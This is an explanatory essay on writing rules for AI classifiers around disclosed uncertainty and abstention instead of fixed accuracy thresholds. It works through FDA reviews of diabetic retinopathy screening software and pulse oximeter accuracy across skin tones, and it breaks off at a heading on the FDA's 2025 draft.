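# Writing AI rules around disclosed uncertainty instead of required error rates

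## Two ways to write the rule

Many AI systems in everyday use sort cases. They check chest X-rays for pneumonia, predict whether borrowers will repay, match faces in photographs to names, or rank job applicants. All such systems make errors, and the people harmed usually had no say in choosing the system. Legislators and regulators have responded with rules about error, which follow two basic designs.

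The older design is the accuracy threshold: a number that a system must reach in a specified test before anyone may sell it or use it. A required maximum error rate is the same thing stated the other way round, since "at least 95% right" means "at most 5% wrong". The alternative sets no number. It obliges makers and users to disclose how far the system may be wrong, to let it decline cases it cannot judge, and to open it to audit, meaning a check of the system, or of claims about it, by someone other than the people who built it. For the pneumonia program, the two designs might read like this:

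> *Threshold clause.* No person may sell the tool unless it gives the correct answer in at least 95% of the cases in the approved test.

> *Disclosure clause.* The maker shall publish the tool's measured accuracy, the margin of error of that measurement, and the tool's known limits. The tool shall state with each answer the probability that the answer is right, and shall give no answer when that probability is too low. An auditor independent of the maker shall check these statements every year.

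A hospital's purchasing officer could apply the threshold clause in an afternoon, but what the clause requires depends mostly on how "approved test" is defined. Somebody has to decide which patients the test includes, who settles the correct answer when radiologists disagree, and whether a case counts if the tool gives no answer. The disclosure clause leaves "too low" undefined, and it combines several statements that people tend to call by one name.

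### Three kinds of disclosed uncertainty

Suppose the tool reads 1,000 test X-rays and gets 900 right. Another 1,000 patients would have produced a slightly different score. A confidence interval is the range of true values compatible with a test result, given the limited number of cases in the test. At the customary 95% confidence level, the interval here is about 88% to 92%. If the tool had read only 100 X-rays and gotten 90 right, the interval would be about 83% to 94%. The interval describes the tool's overall accuracy, so a doctor can't use it to judge the reading for a particular patient. It also accounts only for chance differences in which patients were tested. If the hospital's patients differ from the test patients, the interval is no guide to the tool's accuracy there.

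A probability attached to a single output ("pneumonia, 80%") is about the individual patient. Its usefulness depends on calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match outcomes. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, give the example of a network that examines possible tumors. If the network is calibrated, 40% of the segments to which it assigns a 40% risk are malignant. People can use calibrated probabilities to plan. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) explains that someone who acts on them as if they were the true probabilities will, on average, suffer exactly the losses they imply.

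A firm can also disclose uncertainty in a written statement of limits, such as a line in the manual saying that nobody has tested the tool on children. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) describes the usual format, the model card, a short document with basic facts such as the type of model and the data behind it. Firms had so far published these cards voluntarily. A written statement can cover a danger that the probabilities miss. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguous cases, where the evidence in the X-ray is mixed, from novel ones, which resemble nothing in the training data. Many common models learn only the line between sick and healthy, so they cannot detect that an image is novel and may return a confident answer to it.

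If a law requires only that a firm "disclose uncertainty", the firm could comply by making the cheapest of these statements, which will often be the paragraph in the manual.

### What abstention does to an accuracy figure

Abstention means that a system withholds its output on a case, which then goes to a person, goes to another test or is not handled further. Coverage is the share of cases on which the system gives an output. Abstention matters under both designs, because a maker can also use it to pass an accuracy threshold.

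Take the tool with 100 errors in 1,000 cases. At 90% it fails the threshold clause. The maker leaves the model alone and sets it to decline the 150 cases about which it is least certain. Those 150 held 60 of the errors. The tool now answers 850 cases with 40 errors, which is 95.3%, and it passes, at a coverage of 85%. (It passes narrowly. The confidence interval around 95.3% on 850 cases runs from about 94% to 97%, so the true figure may be below the bar, and a careful clause would say whether the measured score or the lower end of the interval has to clear it.)

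Some of this improvement is real. If the tool had declined 150 cases at random, they would have included about 15 errors and the accuracy would have stayed at 90%. The tool's confidence scores therefore carry information, though far less than they could. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) gives the upper limit. If a tool is right on a share *a* of all cases and answers a share *c* of them, a perfect ranking of cases from surest to least sure would give an accuracy of 100% when *c* is no larger than *a*, and *a*/*c* otherwise. With *a* at 90% and *c* at 85%, all 100 errors would be among the declined cases. A perfect ranking would reach 95% accuracy after declining just 53 cases, since 900 right answers out of 947 is 95.04%.

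Real tools fall short of that limit for several reasons, including inherently unpredictable cases and scores that rank confident errors above hesitant correct answers. Rabanser and Papernot found that rescaling a tool's probabilities, the standard fix for bad calibration, has little effect on which cases the tool declines, because it rarely changes how the cases are ranked. This matters for the disclosure clause because a tool can pass a calibration audit and still abstain on the wrong patients.

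What the patients get out of the 95.3% is a separate matter. Before the change 900 of the 1,000 received a right answer from the tool. Now 810 do, 40 receive a wrong one, and 150 receive none. The result for the whole clinic depends on who or what takes over those 150:

| Who judges the 150 declined cases | Errors among the 150 | Errors in all 1,000 | Accuracy over all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor right on half of them | 75 | 115 | 88.5% |
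| A doctor no better on them than the tool (60% right) | 60 | 100 | 90.0% |
| A doctor right on 80% | 30 | 70 | 93.0% |
| A doctor right on 90% | 15 | 55 | 94.5% |
| Nobody | 150 patients without an answer | – | 81% receive a right answer |

For the whole clinic to reach 95%, the doctor would have to be right on 140 (93.3%) of the 150 cases that the tool selected for their difficulty.

Hendrickx and colleagues note that a maker can always raise a tool's accuracy by having it answer only the cases where its confidence is highest, and they list three ways to score a tool that abstains. The first is accuracy on the answered cases, which is 95.3% in the example. The second compares the error rate among declined cases with the overall error rate, here 40% against 10%. The third counts every case that the tool either answered correctly or declined when it would have been wrong, which gives 810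 plus 60 cases, or 87%. That is lower than the 90% the tool scored when it answered everything, because it would have got 90 of the 150 declined cases right. A threshold clause that counts only answered cases uses the most flattering of these measures.

A regulator also cannot look up the doctor's accuracy in advance, because it changes with how the doctor and the model work together. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) studied how well people and a model could tell whether an animal was present in photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. On existing labels, the model was right on 97.2% of images and individual volunteers on 96.1%, while an ideal division of the images between them would have reached 99.4%. The researchers then showed people 80 images that the model had declined to classify, and varied what they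 told people about the model. People judged markedly better when they knew that the model had declined but did not see its guess.

Results in medicine are more mixed. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested clinicians on cases of possible pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. The researchers themselves picked out the 28 of 135 predictions on which the model was nearly always wrong, and had the system withhold them. Clinicians then showed less automation bias, the habit of following a machine's bad advice, but they also missed more illness, even though the withheld cases were far better chosen than a real tool's would be. Results improve when the system learns what its human partners are good at. The teams in *Who Should Predict?* (2023) often beat both the person and the model working alone, and did better than teams in which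 the model handed over the cases that were hard for it.

All this assumes that the tool does decline. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) tested language models on medical questions with information removed. When human annotators thought the models should abstain, they did so only 13% of the time.

### Chow's rule

The standard rule for when a tool should decline to answer goes back to *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), a paper by the engineer C. K. Chow. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer, and *d* for declining. If the tool's best answer has probability *p* of being right, the average penalty for answering is 1 − *p*, while the penalty for declining is always *d*. The tool should therefore answer only when 1 − *p* is less than *d*, which means *p* must exceed 1 − *d*. The cut-off is 80% if the penalty for declining is a fifth of the penalty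 for an error, and 95% if it is a twentieth.

That second 95% is a very different requirement from the one in the threshold clause, which is an average over the answered cases. High accuracy on easy cases can therefore offset low accuracy on hard ones. The 850 answered X-rays might be 750 plain ones with 5 errors and 100 difficult ones with 35. The average would still be 95.3%, but each patient in the difficult group would have only a 65% chance of a right answer. Chow's rule with *d* at a twentieth would send all 100 to a doctor.

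The rule also shows that the value judgment lies in setting *d*, the harm from whatever happens to a patient when the tool declines to answer. With a radiologist down the corridor, *d* is small. In a clinic without one, the patient may go home undiagnosed, and *d* approaches the harm of an error. Once *d* reaches half the harm of an error, a tool that chooses between two answers should never decline, since the likelier answer always has at least an even chance of being right. Missing a pneumonia is also presumably worse than a false alarm, but the simple form of the rule counts them equally. Kaminski, in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, warns that this style of regulation can pass off policy decisions as technical ones. Setting *d* is such a decision, and so is choosing the 95% in a threshold. Test designers face the same choice when they decide how many points to take off for a wrong answer.

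Chow's rule needs good probabilities, though not perfect ones. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, point out that with a cut-off of 80% it makes no difference whether the true probability is 88% or 96%, because the tool should answer either way. Errors near the cut-off do matter, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule is no longer the best one when its probabilities are wrong. That is the main argument for requiring calibration by law.

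### Calibrated and useless

Calibration alone is a weak requirement, however. Suppose 10% of the patients who come for an X-ray have pneumonia, and a tool ignores the image and reports a 10% chance of pneumonia for everyone. The tool is perfectly calibrated, because 10% of the patients given that figure are ill, but its reports don't help doctors identify which patients have pneumonia.

*Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) shows that a tool's squared error (the average squared gap between prediction and outcome) equals the natural variation of the outcome, minus the tool's sharpness (how much of that variation its predictions explain), plus its calibration error. For the tool that always predicts 10%, the variation is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and sharpness and calibration error are both zero, so its squared error is 0.09. A tool that predicted every outcome perfectly would have a squared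 error of zero, but its calibration error would also be zero, so an auditor who looked only at calibration could not tell the two tools apart.

A disclosure rule that relies on a calibration score has a worse problem, which Hartline and colleagues found in every calibration measure known before their paper. Replacing a set of predictions with their average never worsens the score and often improves it. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups cases by stated probability and averages the gap between that probability and the observed frequency. If patients' true risks are scattered between one third and two thirds, a tool that reports each patient's true risk gives a slightly different number for each. Each group then contains one patient, who is either ill or well, so every gap is at least one third. A tool that gives everyone 50% has one large group and a gap close to zero. A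 regulator who required a low calibration error would therefore give makers an incentive to replace distinct predictions with averages.

A proposed substitute splits the predictions into two groups at a random cut-off, squares the gap between total predictions and total outcomes in each group, and averages over all possible cut-offs. A tool then gets its best expected score by stating the true probabilities. This removes the reward for vagueness, but the measure still assesses only calibration, so a rule meant to produce informative probabilities must also require sharpness or a low squared error.

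### Where the designs sit among types of regulation

Rules of both kinds are much older than AI. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) sort regulation by the stage of a firm's work at which it intervenes. Technology-based rules prescribe equipment or steps. Performance-based rules specify a result and let the firm choose how to achieve it. Management-based rules require the firm to study its own hazards, write a plan for dealing with them and keep records that inspectors or outside auditors can examine. American meat plants moved toward this last type in 1996, partly because inspectors could not detect microbes by looking at and smelling carcasses.

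The threshold clause is performance-based. The disclosure clause is a hybrid, because its audit is a typical tool of management-based regulation, while its duty to build in abstention prescribes a product feature, which looks more like a technology rule. Coglianese and Lazer classify disclosure itself differently depending on its purpose. They regard it as a goal in its own right when it serves to inform the public, and as an elementary form of management-based regulation when it serves to make managers attend to the harm their firm does.

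Their test for choosing a rule is how cheaply the government can measure the result and how alike the firms are. A performance rule is viable where measurement is cheap, and it lets firms find the least costly way to comply. By their test, the case for management-based rules is strongest where measurement is expensive and firms differ widely.

The best general argument for a threshold is that, for a narrow task with a known right answer, one test can serve every product, and only the tester has to understand how the product works. This matters a good deal because people find probabilities hard to use, as Bondi and colleagues note. Even Coglianese and Crum, who argue against fixed limits for AI in general, would hold an AI-assisted braking system to the same test as any other brakes. The usual objection is that firms learn to design for the test. *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of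 Performance-Based Regulation* (The Regulatory Review, 2015) gives the example of airbags designed around a dummy the size of an average man.

The best case for disclosure, abstention and audit starts with how much AI tools vary. They are built differently, change after release and are used in ways no regulator foresaw, so Coglianese and Crum think it unrealistic to govern AI as a whole through uniform performance tests. Chow's rule provides another reason. The same error can harm some users more than others, and an informative, calibrated probability lets each user apply the right cut-off, whereas a threshold imposes one number on all of them. Coglianese and Crum also cite some evidence from other fields, including studies that found less toxic air pollution in states with planning laws and less foodborne illness after the food-safety rules. But the design of these rules matters too. The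 Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals, one of Coglianese and Lazer's cases, required firms to write plans but not to follow them, and kept the plans from the public.

An auditor can check a stated probability of 80% only by finding out what happened to the patients who received it. A threshold test needs the same information, so disclosure offers little advantage in measurement. If nobody can establish the right answers, neither rule can be checked. A disclosure rule does spare the regulator from choosing a single number, but it needs competent auditors year after year. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, written soon after the American executive order on AI of October 2023, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues found no federal agency with the position or the resources to audit AI systems, and thought the independence of private auditors notoriously hard to secure.

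## Software that screens for diabetic eye disease

American law treats software that diagnoses disease as a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews it before anyone may sell it. On April 11, 2018, the agency authorized IDx-DR, a program made by the Iowa company IDx to detect diabetic retinopathy. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and is the main cause of blindness among working-age Americans. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the trial behind the decision and describes IDx-DR as the first AI system in any field of medicine that the FDA allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician also interpreting the image.

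Treatment works best when doctors catch retinopathy early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye exams. IDx-DR moves the exam into the primary care office. A staff member takes two photographs of each eye, and a first algorithm checks whether they are in focus, well exposed and aimed at the right part of the retina. If three attempts fail, the staff member widens the patient's pupils with eye drops and tries up to three more times. Once the photographs pass, a second algorithm reports whether it has detected "more than mild" retinopathy. If they never pass, the result is "insufficient quality".

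The third result is an abstention, but the software returns it only for bad photographs, not for doubtful diagnoses. A patient with a borderline retina gets a yes or no like everyone else, without a probability, so the doctor cannot apply a cut-off like Chow's.

### The trial and its two pairs of numbers

In the first half of 2017 the researchers enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care offices. The people who ran the software had never photographed an eye and had four hours of training. At the same visit a professional photographer took wide-angle stereo photographs and a scan of each retina. Three expert readers at a center in Wisconsin graded these without seeing the software's results, and the majority view counted as the right answer. IDx paid for the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software beforehand and kept the images and results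 from the company until the data were final.

Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a page in an online database of device decisions, reproduces the FDA's account of its decision. The account gives thresholds of 85% for sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and 82.5% for specificity, the share of people without it whom the test clears. Among the 819 participants analyzed, the software flagged 173 of the 198 who had the disease (87.4%) and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not (89.5%). Partway through the study, the researchers had begun recruiting people with high blood sugar to be sure of finding enough cases. Correcting for this changed the figures to 87.2% and 90.7%.

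Both scores are above the thresholds, but the FDA's confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.9% to 92.9%, so the true figure could well be below 85%. The trial did not have to rule that out. Abràmoff and colleagues explain that the formal test was whether the results ruled out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. They used 85% and 82.5% to calculate how many people to enroll. With 198 diseased participants, a measured sensitivity of about 81% would have been enough to rule out 75%. Either 75% or 85% could therefore be called the sensitivity threshold, and the FDA's summary features the higher one.

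The choice of test affected the result at least as much as the choice of threshold. Abràmoff and colleagues note that an almost identical version of the software had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory collection of images. They attribute the ten-point drop to beginners taking the photographs, a reference method that covered more than twice as much of the retina, and a study design that left less room for picking convenient patients. They also cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists, examining patients directly, found only 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by a comparable standard. Even 81% sensitivity would have been a large improvement for a patient who would otherwise have had no exam.

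A single sensitivity figure also doesn't show how severe the missed cases were. Most of the 25 people the software missed had disease just above the threshold for "more than mild". The software caught every participant at level 43 or higher on the standard severity scale, including all 16 with the most advanced form.

### The people without a result

These percentages leave out 81 of the 900 participants. Eight did not complete the procedures. For some of the other 73, the Wisconsin readers could not complete a grading, so there was nothing to check the software's result against. For the rest, the readers completed a grading but the software gave no result. The FDA counted 38 people in this last group, 10 of whom had the disease.

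The headline sensitivity leaves those ten out. Counting them requires a decision about what an "insufficient quality" result means for the patient:

| Treatment of the 38 people whom the software could not grade | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the trial | 173/198 = 87.4% | 556/621 = 89.5% |
| Sent home as if healthy | 173/208 = 83.2% | 584/649 = 90.0% |
| Referred to an eye doctor | 183/208 = 88.0% | 556/649 = 85.7% |

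If the office sends home the patients who got no result, sensitivity falls to 83.2%, below the 85% threshold. (The interval runs from about 77% to 88%, so the result would still have ruled out 75%.) If the office refers them all, sensitivity rises slightly and 28 patients visit an eye doctor needlessly, but specificity stays above its threshold. The FDA chose the second course, warning users that a patient with no result should always get an immediate retest or a referral. The device therefore meets both thresholds when all patients are counted, provided that busy primary care offices follow the instructions, and the trial did not test whether they would.

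The FDA did publish a worst case for the other group, the 35 people without a reference grading. It assumed that all of them had the disease and calculated a sensitivity of 80.7%, with an interval from 76.7% to 84.2%. The software cannot have missed all 35 in this calculation, because detecting 173 out of 233 people would give a sensitivity of 74.2%. Abràmoff and colleagues describe the calculation differently. They assumed that the readers would have contradicted the software about every ungraded person, so only the people whom the software had cleared became missed cases. They conclude that the trial would still have succeeded, because the lower end of the interval is above 75%.

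Neither calculation combines the two groups. A sensitivity of 80.7% corresponds to roughly 16 additional missed cases (173 out of 214 is 80.8%). Also counting as missed the ten people with disease whom the software could not grade gives 173 out of 224, or 77.2%, with an interval from about 71% to 82%, which no longer excludes 75%. The software is very unlikely to have been wrong about every ungraded person. Still, the trial's pass depends to some degree on the people missing from it, which the headline figures do not show.

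The counts in the FDA's summary, as Innolitics reproduces it, do not fully agree either. One passage lists 40 people without a reference grading and 33 without a result from the software, while another lists 35 and 38. Both pairs add up to 73. The agency also reports that 96.1% of the people with a reference grading got a result. That matches the first pair (819 out of 852) but not the second (819 out of 857, or 95.6%). The trial paper uses the first pair throughout. Ten people with disease appear in both versions, so the sensitivities in the table do not change, and the specificities change by less than a percentage point.

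The 73 also differed from the people in the analysis. Nearly half of them (35) had clouded lenses, or lenses that nobody could grade, compared with 10% of those analyzed. Black participants made up 47% of the 73 and 28% of the rest. Abràmoff and colleagues report a significant difference for lenses and none for race, though a simple comparison of the two percentages for race suggests a gap that chance would rarely produce. Published accuracy figures are least informative about the patients a system most often turns away, who here seem to have included a disproportionate number of people with cataracts.

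### A regulation without a number

IDx-DR was a new type of device, so it went through De Novo classification. When the FDA grants a De Novo request, it also creates a legal category for the device. Later products can enter that category by a shorter route, known as 510(k), if they are "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market. IDx-DR's category is "retinal diagnostic software device", which the FDA's *Medical Devices; Ophthalmic Devices; Classification of the Retinal Diagnostic Software Device* (2022) added to the Code of Federal Regulations as 21 CFR 886.1100.

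The regulation does not include the 85% and 82.5% minimums, or any others. A maker must measure sensitivity, specificity and the predictive values, which are the shares of positive and negative results that are correct, and give a confidence interval for each. It may not treat several images from one patient as independent evidence without a good reason, because that would make the intervals too narrow. It must also measure how much results vary with the operator and the camera, provide a training program, and run human-factors tests to check whether the training enables real users to operate the device properly. A written protocol must state how large a change to the device could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. The label must give the results for each output, with confidence intervals, and describe the patients and clinics in the study.

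The regulation is mostly a disclosure rule, with some of the planning duties that Coglianese and Lazer call management-based. On its own, it would allow a program with a sensitivity of 60% if the maker honestly reported the interval around that figure. The FDA would have to block such a program using its own judgment, when it agrees on a trial's goals or decides whether a new program is equivalent to those already on sale. The regulation also has no rule for counting people who get no result. Makers must evaluate performance "across the range of available device outcomes", which might include "insufficient quality", but a maker could report that outcome separately and leave those patients out of the sensitivity calculation, as IDx did.

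This arrangement lets the FDA adjust the goals as the technology improves, without amending the code, but outsiders have to piece together the standard from individual product summaries.

### A device that missed one of its goals

The FDA cleared AEYE Health's program AEYE-DS on November 10, 2022 under file number K221183. The company's summary, posted by the FDA and reproduced by Innolitics, sets goals of 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity. These goals are numerically close to the IDx-DR thresholds, but the lower end of the confidence interval had to meet them, which is much harder than meeting them with the score itself.

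The main test used one photograph per eye, and a secondary test used two:

| | Sensitivity (lower end of interval) | Goal | Specificity (lower end of interval) | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One photograph per eye | 93.0% (83.3%) | 82% | 91.4% (88.2%) | 87% |
| Two photographs per eye | 94.7% (85.6%) | 82% | 88.6% (85.2%) | 87% |

So the FDA cleared a device that had missed a secondary performance goal, though it had met both primary goals. The clearance covers using the software with either one or two photographs per eye. AEYE Health argued in the summary that the lower specificity would only send more healthy people for a follow-up exam, which "does not involve any risks", and that most users would take one photograph per eye anyway. The increase in false positives was modest. Of the 405 people without the disease, the software wrongly flagged 35 with one photograph per eye and 46 with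 two. But the company went too far in adding that the software would not miss people who had the disease, since its sensitivity of 94.7% means that it missed three of the 57 patients who did.

The later goals nearly equal the lower ends of IDx-DR's uncorrected intervals, 81.9% and 86.9%, and IDx-DR would have narrowly failed both. Neither summary gives the source of these goals, but the match suggests that the first device's results had become the benchmark for the second. If so, there was a threshold in force, which companies could find only in an earlier competitor's file.

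The AEYE-DS case also lets us compare what a company disclosed to its regulator with what it later chose to publish. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026), a paper from AEYE Health and outside collaborators, reports the one-photograph results and states that the system exceeded its goals, but does not mention the two-photograph test. It also presents two studies with a handheld camera as exceeding 82% sensitivity and 87% specificity. The scores did exceed those levels, with sensitivities of 92% and 93% and specificities of 94% and 89%. But the lower ends of the intervals were 79% and 80% for sensitivity, and 85% for specificity in the second study, so neither study would have passed under the rule in the 2022 summary. The paper does not make clear which rule applied when the FDA cleared the handheld version.

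On this evidence, the required document was more candid than the voluntary one but not more carefully checked. According to the 2022 summary, 53% of the participants were African-American. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues report that 29% were African-American and 53% were women, so a few words seem to have dropped out of the summary's sentence without anyone noticing before the FDA posted it. Anyone who relied on the summary to judge how well the trial represented Black patients would have been badly misled.

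Good scores and full labels do not ensure that a device gets used. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues, who have a competing product, cite research finding that IDx-DR and EyeArt, another early system, account for under 0.1% of American screenings. They attribute this to the time needed to get several good photographs of each eye, which can reach 30 minutes, and to the need for eye drops in roughly one patient in four. They also consider sensitivity below 90% too low for wide use, a higher standard than the FDA set for either company.

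### The 2025 draft guidance

21 CFR 886.1100 covers only retinal software. The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) proposes a common set of expectations for AI devices of every kind. The guidance would not be binding even in final form, and "should" in it means a recommendation.

The FDA's guidance contains no general accuracy threshold. Each maker should set its own criteria for success before the study begins and justify them on clinical grounds. The FDA is firmer about how to judge the result. Every performance estimate on the label should have a confidence interval, and the main analysis should generally compare the lower end of that interval with the goal, rather than the estimate alone. By that rule, IDx-DR's result would have passed against a goal of 75% and failed against 85%, so a maker would have to state clearly which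 figure was the goal.

The agency wants results broken down by sex, age, race, ethnicity and severity of disease, and also by clinic and type of equipment. One reason is that a model can learn a false shortcut, for example if most of the sick patients in its training data came from one demographic group. But the subgroups don't have to be large enough for firm conclusions unless the manufacturer makes a specific claim about one of them. The AEYE-DS trial had 57 people with the disease. Dividing them by race or age leaves groups so small that even a serious weakness could go undetected, so the company's finding of "no significant effects" offers little reassurance.

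The FDA's draft recommendations on the uncertainty of outputs are its least definite. The FDA suggests studies of repeatability and reproducibility, in which operators test the same patient several times, with the same equipment and then with different equipment. IDx had done this in 2018, photographing 24 people ten times each, and the software gave the same result every time for 23 of them. Such results are useful, but a device can be consistently wrong, so a doctor can't use them to judge the chance of an error in one patient's result. The FDA also says makers should explain any calibration of a model's output, and it includes calibration plots among its suggested methods for devices that produce a risk score. In the public summary, a maker should describe the statistical confidence of the device's predictions "as applicable". A company whose device answers only yes or no could reasonably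 conclude that this does not apply to it.

The draft is much more specific about abstention. The FDA warns that a filter for photograph quality can raise a device's score, just as the pneumonia tool's refusals raised its score, because some of the rejected photographs may be good pictures of difficult cases. The agency recommends that makers report the share of cases the filter removes, then recalculate accuracy as if the model had gotten all of them wrong. For IDx-DR, this would give a sensitivity of 83.2% and a specificity of 85.7%. The FDA could have published both figures in 2018 from the counts it already had.

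The FDA cautions that telling users about a significant clinical risk, including poor performance in some group of patients, may not be enough to control that risk. The draft encourages makers to monitor performance after a product is on sale, since accuracy can decline as patients or equipment change. But the FDA generally does not require a monitoring plan for devices that take the 510(k) route, as AEYE-DS did.

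Nearly two years later, the guidance is still a draft. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on the lower-priority B-list. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency has since made it a top priority for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, and put guidance on pulse oximeters, the clips that measure blood oxygen through the skin, in the second tier. The FDA also plans draft advice on generative AI, which produces text or images and may have no fixed list of possible answers to score. In an August discussion paper, the FDA (2026) asked for views on how to evaluate devices that use it before sale and monitor them afterward.

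## Pulse oximeters and skin color

A pulse oximeter is a clip, usually worn on a fingertip, that estimates how much oxygen a patient's blood carries. It is not an AI system, but it turns sensor data into an estimate without human judgment, and the FDA has long evaluated it against a numerical error limit.

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and shines red and infrared light through it. Blood with oxygen absorbs the two kinds of light in different proportions from blood without it, so the device can calculate oxygen saturation, the percentage of the blood's hemoglobin that is carrying oxygen. The exact way to measure saturation is to analyze blood drawn from an artery. Melanin, the pigment in skin, also absorbs light, which is one reason skin color might affect the oximeter's reading.

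### What the error figure measures

To test an oximeter, researchers lower the oxygen supply of healthy volunteers until their saturation falls in stages to about 70%, and compare the readings with blood samples. Each comparison gives an error, which is the reading minus the blood result, in percentage points. The standard summary is the root mean square error, the square root of the average squared error. Its square has two parts:

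> (root mean square error)² = bias² + variance

Bias is the average error, so it is positive if the device tends to read high. Variance is the square of the standard deviation and measures how widely the errors scatter around their average. A device with no bias and a standard deviation of 3 points has an error of 3%. If its errors follow a bell curve, about two thirds of its readings are within 3 points of the true value, and about one in 20 is off by more than 6 points.

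Squaring removes the sign, although reading high and reading low harm patients in different ways. Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, studied devices that England's health service supplied to covid patients at home, with instructions to seek medical help at 94% or below. Take a patient whose true saturation is 91%, and an oximeter whose errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points:

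| Bias | Root mean square error | Chance of a falsely reassuring reading (above 94%) |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 3.6% | 0.1% |
| 0 | 2.0% | 7% |
| +1 | 2.2% | 16% |
| +3 | 3.6% | 50% |

The first and last devices have the same error, but the first almost never misses this patient, while the last does so half the time. A one-point bias more than doubles the misses but barely changes the error figure.

### How a pooled figure hides a group

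Suppose an oximeter's errors have a standard deviation of 2 points for everyone. It has no bias in people with light skin, who provide 85% of the test readings, and a bias of +3 points in people with dark skin, who provide the other 15%. The average squared error is 4 in the first group and 4 + 9 = 13 in the second. The pooled average is 0.85 × 4 + 0.15 × 13 = 5.35, and its square root is 2.3%, so the device passes a 3% limit. For people with dark skin alone, the error is the square root of 13, or 3.6%, which would fail.

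The 15% comes from the FDA's 2013 guidance, which recommended testing at least ten healthy adults. At least two of them, or 15% if that was more, should be "darkly pigmented", a term the guidance didn't define, so testers judged it by eye. If two of ten participants had dark skin, the bias in their readings could grow to 5 points before the pooled error reached 3%.

Hospital data suggested that the problem was real. In 2020 a study in the New England Journal of Medicine compared oximeter readings at the University of Michigan Hospital with blood tests taken within ten minutes. When the oximeter showed 92% to 96%, the true saturation was below 88% in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from White patients. In intensive care units at 178 other hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%. The study had data on patients' race, not their skin tone, and saturation can change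 in ten minutes. But a delay adds error for everyone, so it does not easily explain a threefold gap. The FDA issued a warning in 2021. MedTech Dive reports that a later study linked the inaccuracy to delays in Black and Hispanic patients' eligibility for covid treatment.

The public could not have found the problem in the FDA's files. Kadija Ferryman of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues searched 767 oximeter clearance summaries for 17 terms related to race, ethnicity or skin color. According to Sleep Review, they found at least one term in 17 of 412 summaries (4.1%) from before the 2013 guidance, 12 of 87 (13.8%) from 2013 to 2015, and 67 of 268 (25%) since 2016. Many of the summaries with a match described participants only as "dark" or "light", or gave only their race or ethnicity.

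The study appeared in JAMA in December 2024, and Ferryman took it as evidence that voluntary guidance has limits. But the study measures only what makers disclosed, and they may have tested more. The FDA has said it required data on participants with different skin pigmentation, and a maker could have submitted such data without mentioning them in the public summary. Either way, a hospital comparing oximeters usually had no published information about their accuracy in dark skin.

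### Thirty-four oximeters under four rules

Hughes, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment*, tested 34 common oximeters in the laboratory and applied four sets of rules to the results. Two came from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes the global technical standard for oximeters, and two from the FDA. The newer pair were the versions that the researchers expected when they designed the study. These are the results for groups of 24 participants, at least a quarter of them with dark skin:

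| Rule | Oximeters that passed |
|---|---|
| ISO standard of 2017: error of at most 4% | 28 of 34 |
| FDA guidance of 2013: error of at most 3% | 22 of 34 |
| Expected ISO standard: limits on the error and on differences in bias by skin tone | 21 of 34 |
| Expected FDA criteria: also limits on both, with statistical proof | 1 of 34 |

Under the 2013 guidance, an oximeter's measured error had to be below 3%. The FDA now wants statistical evidence that the true error is below 3%, so the drop from 22 to 1 does not mean that 21 oximeters were shown to be unsafe. The same change of approach made AEYE-DS's goals harder to meet than IDx-DR's. Gene Pennello, an FDA statistician, explained at the FDA's *Anesthesiology and Respiratory Therapy Devices Panel Meeting* (2024) that an oximeter would need a true error of about 2.5%, or perhaps as low as 2.1%, to have an 80% chance of passing. A good device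 can fail if the test has too few participants to estimate its error precisely, and more devices did pass when Hughes and colleagues used larger groups.

The old rule erred in the other direction. A device with a true error of exactly 3% would pass about half the time, so a maker who tested it twice would have about a three-in-four chance of passing at least once. When Hughes and colleagues simulated different selections of volunteers, 18 of the 34 oximeters could pass or fail depending on who was included. Makers can run their own tests, so they have considerable room to game an accuracy threshold of this kind, and even an honest maker could pass or fail by luck.

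Only 11 of the 34 devices had a more positive bias in dark skin than in light, but *The performance of 11 fingertip pulse oximeters during hypoxemia* found that nine of 11 cheap consumer models did worse in the darkest-skinned participants than in the lightest. Five of the 11 exceeded the 3% limit, and some results contradicted the makers' claims. A general warning that oximeters read high in dark skin would therefore be wrong about many products, and a doctor who subtracted a few points from every dark-skinned patient's reading would sometimes introduce an error.

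### The FDA's 2025 draft

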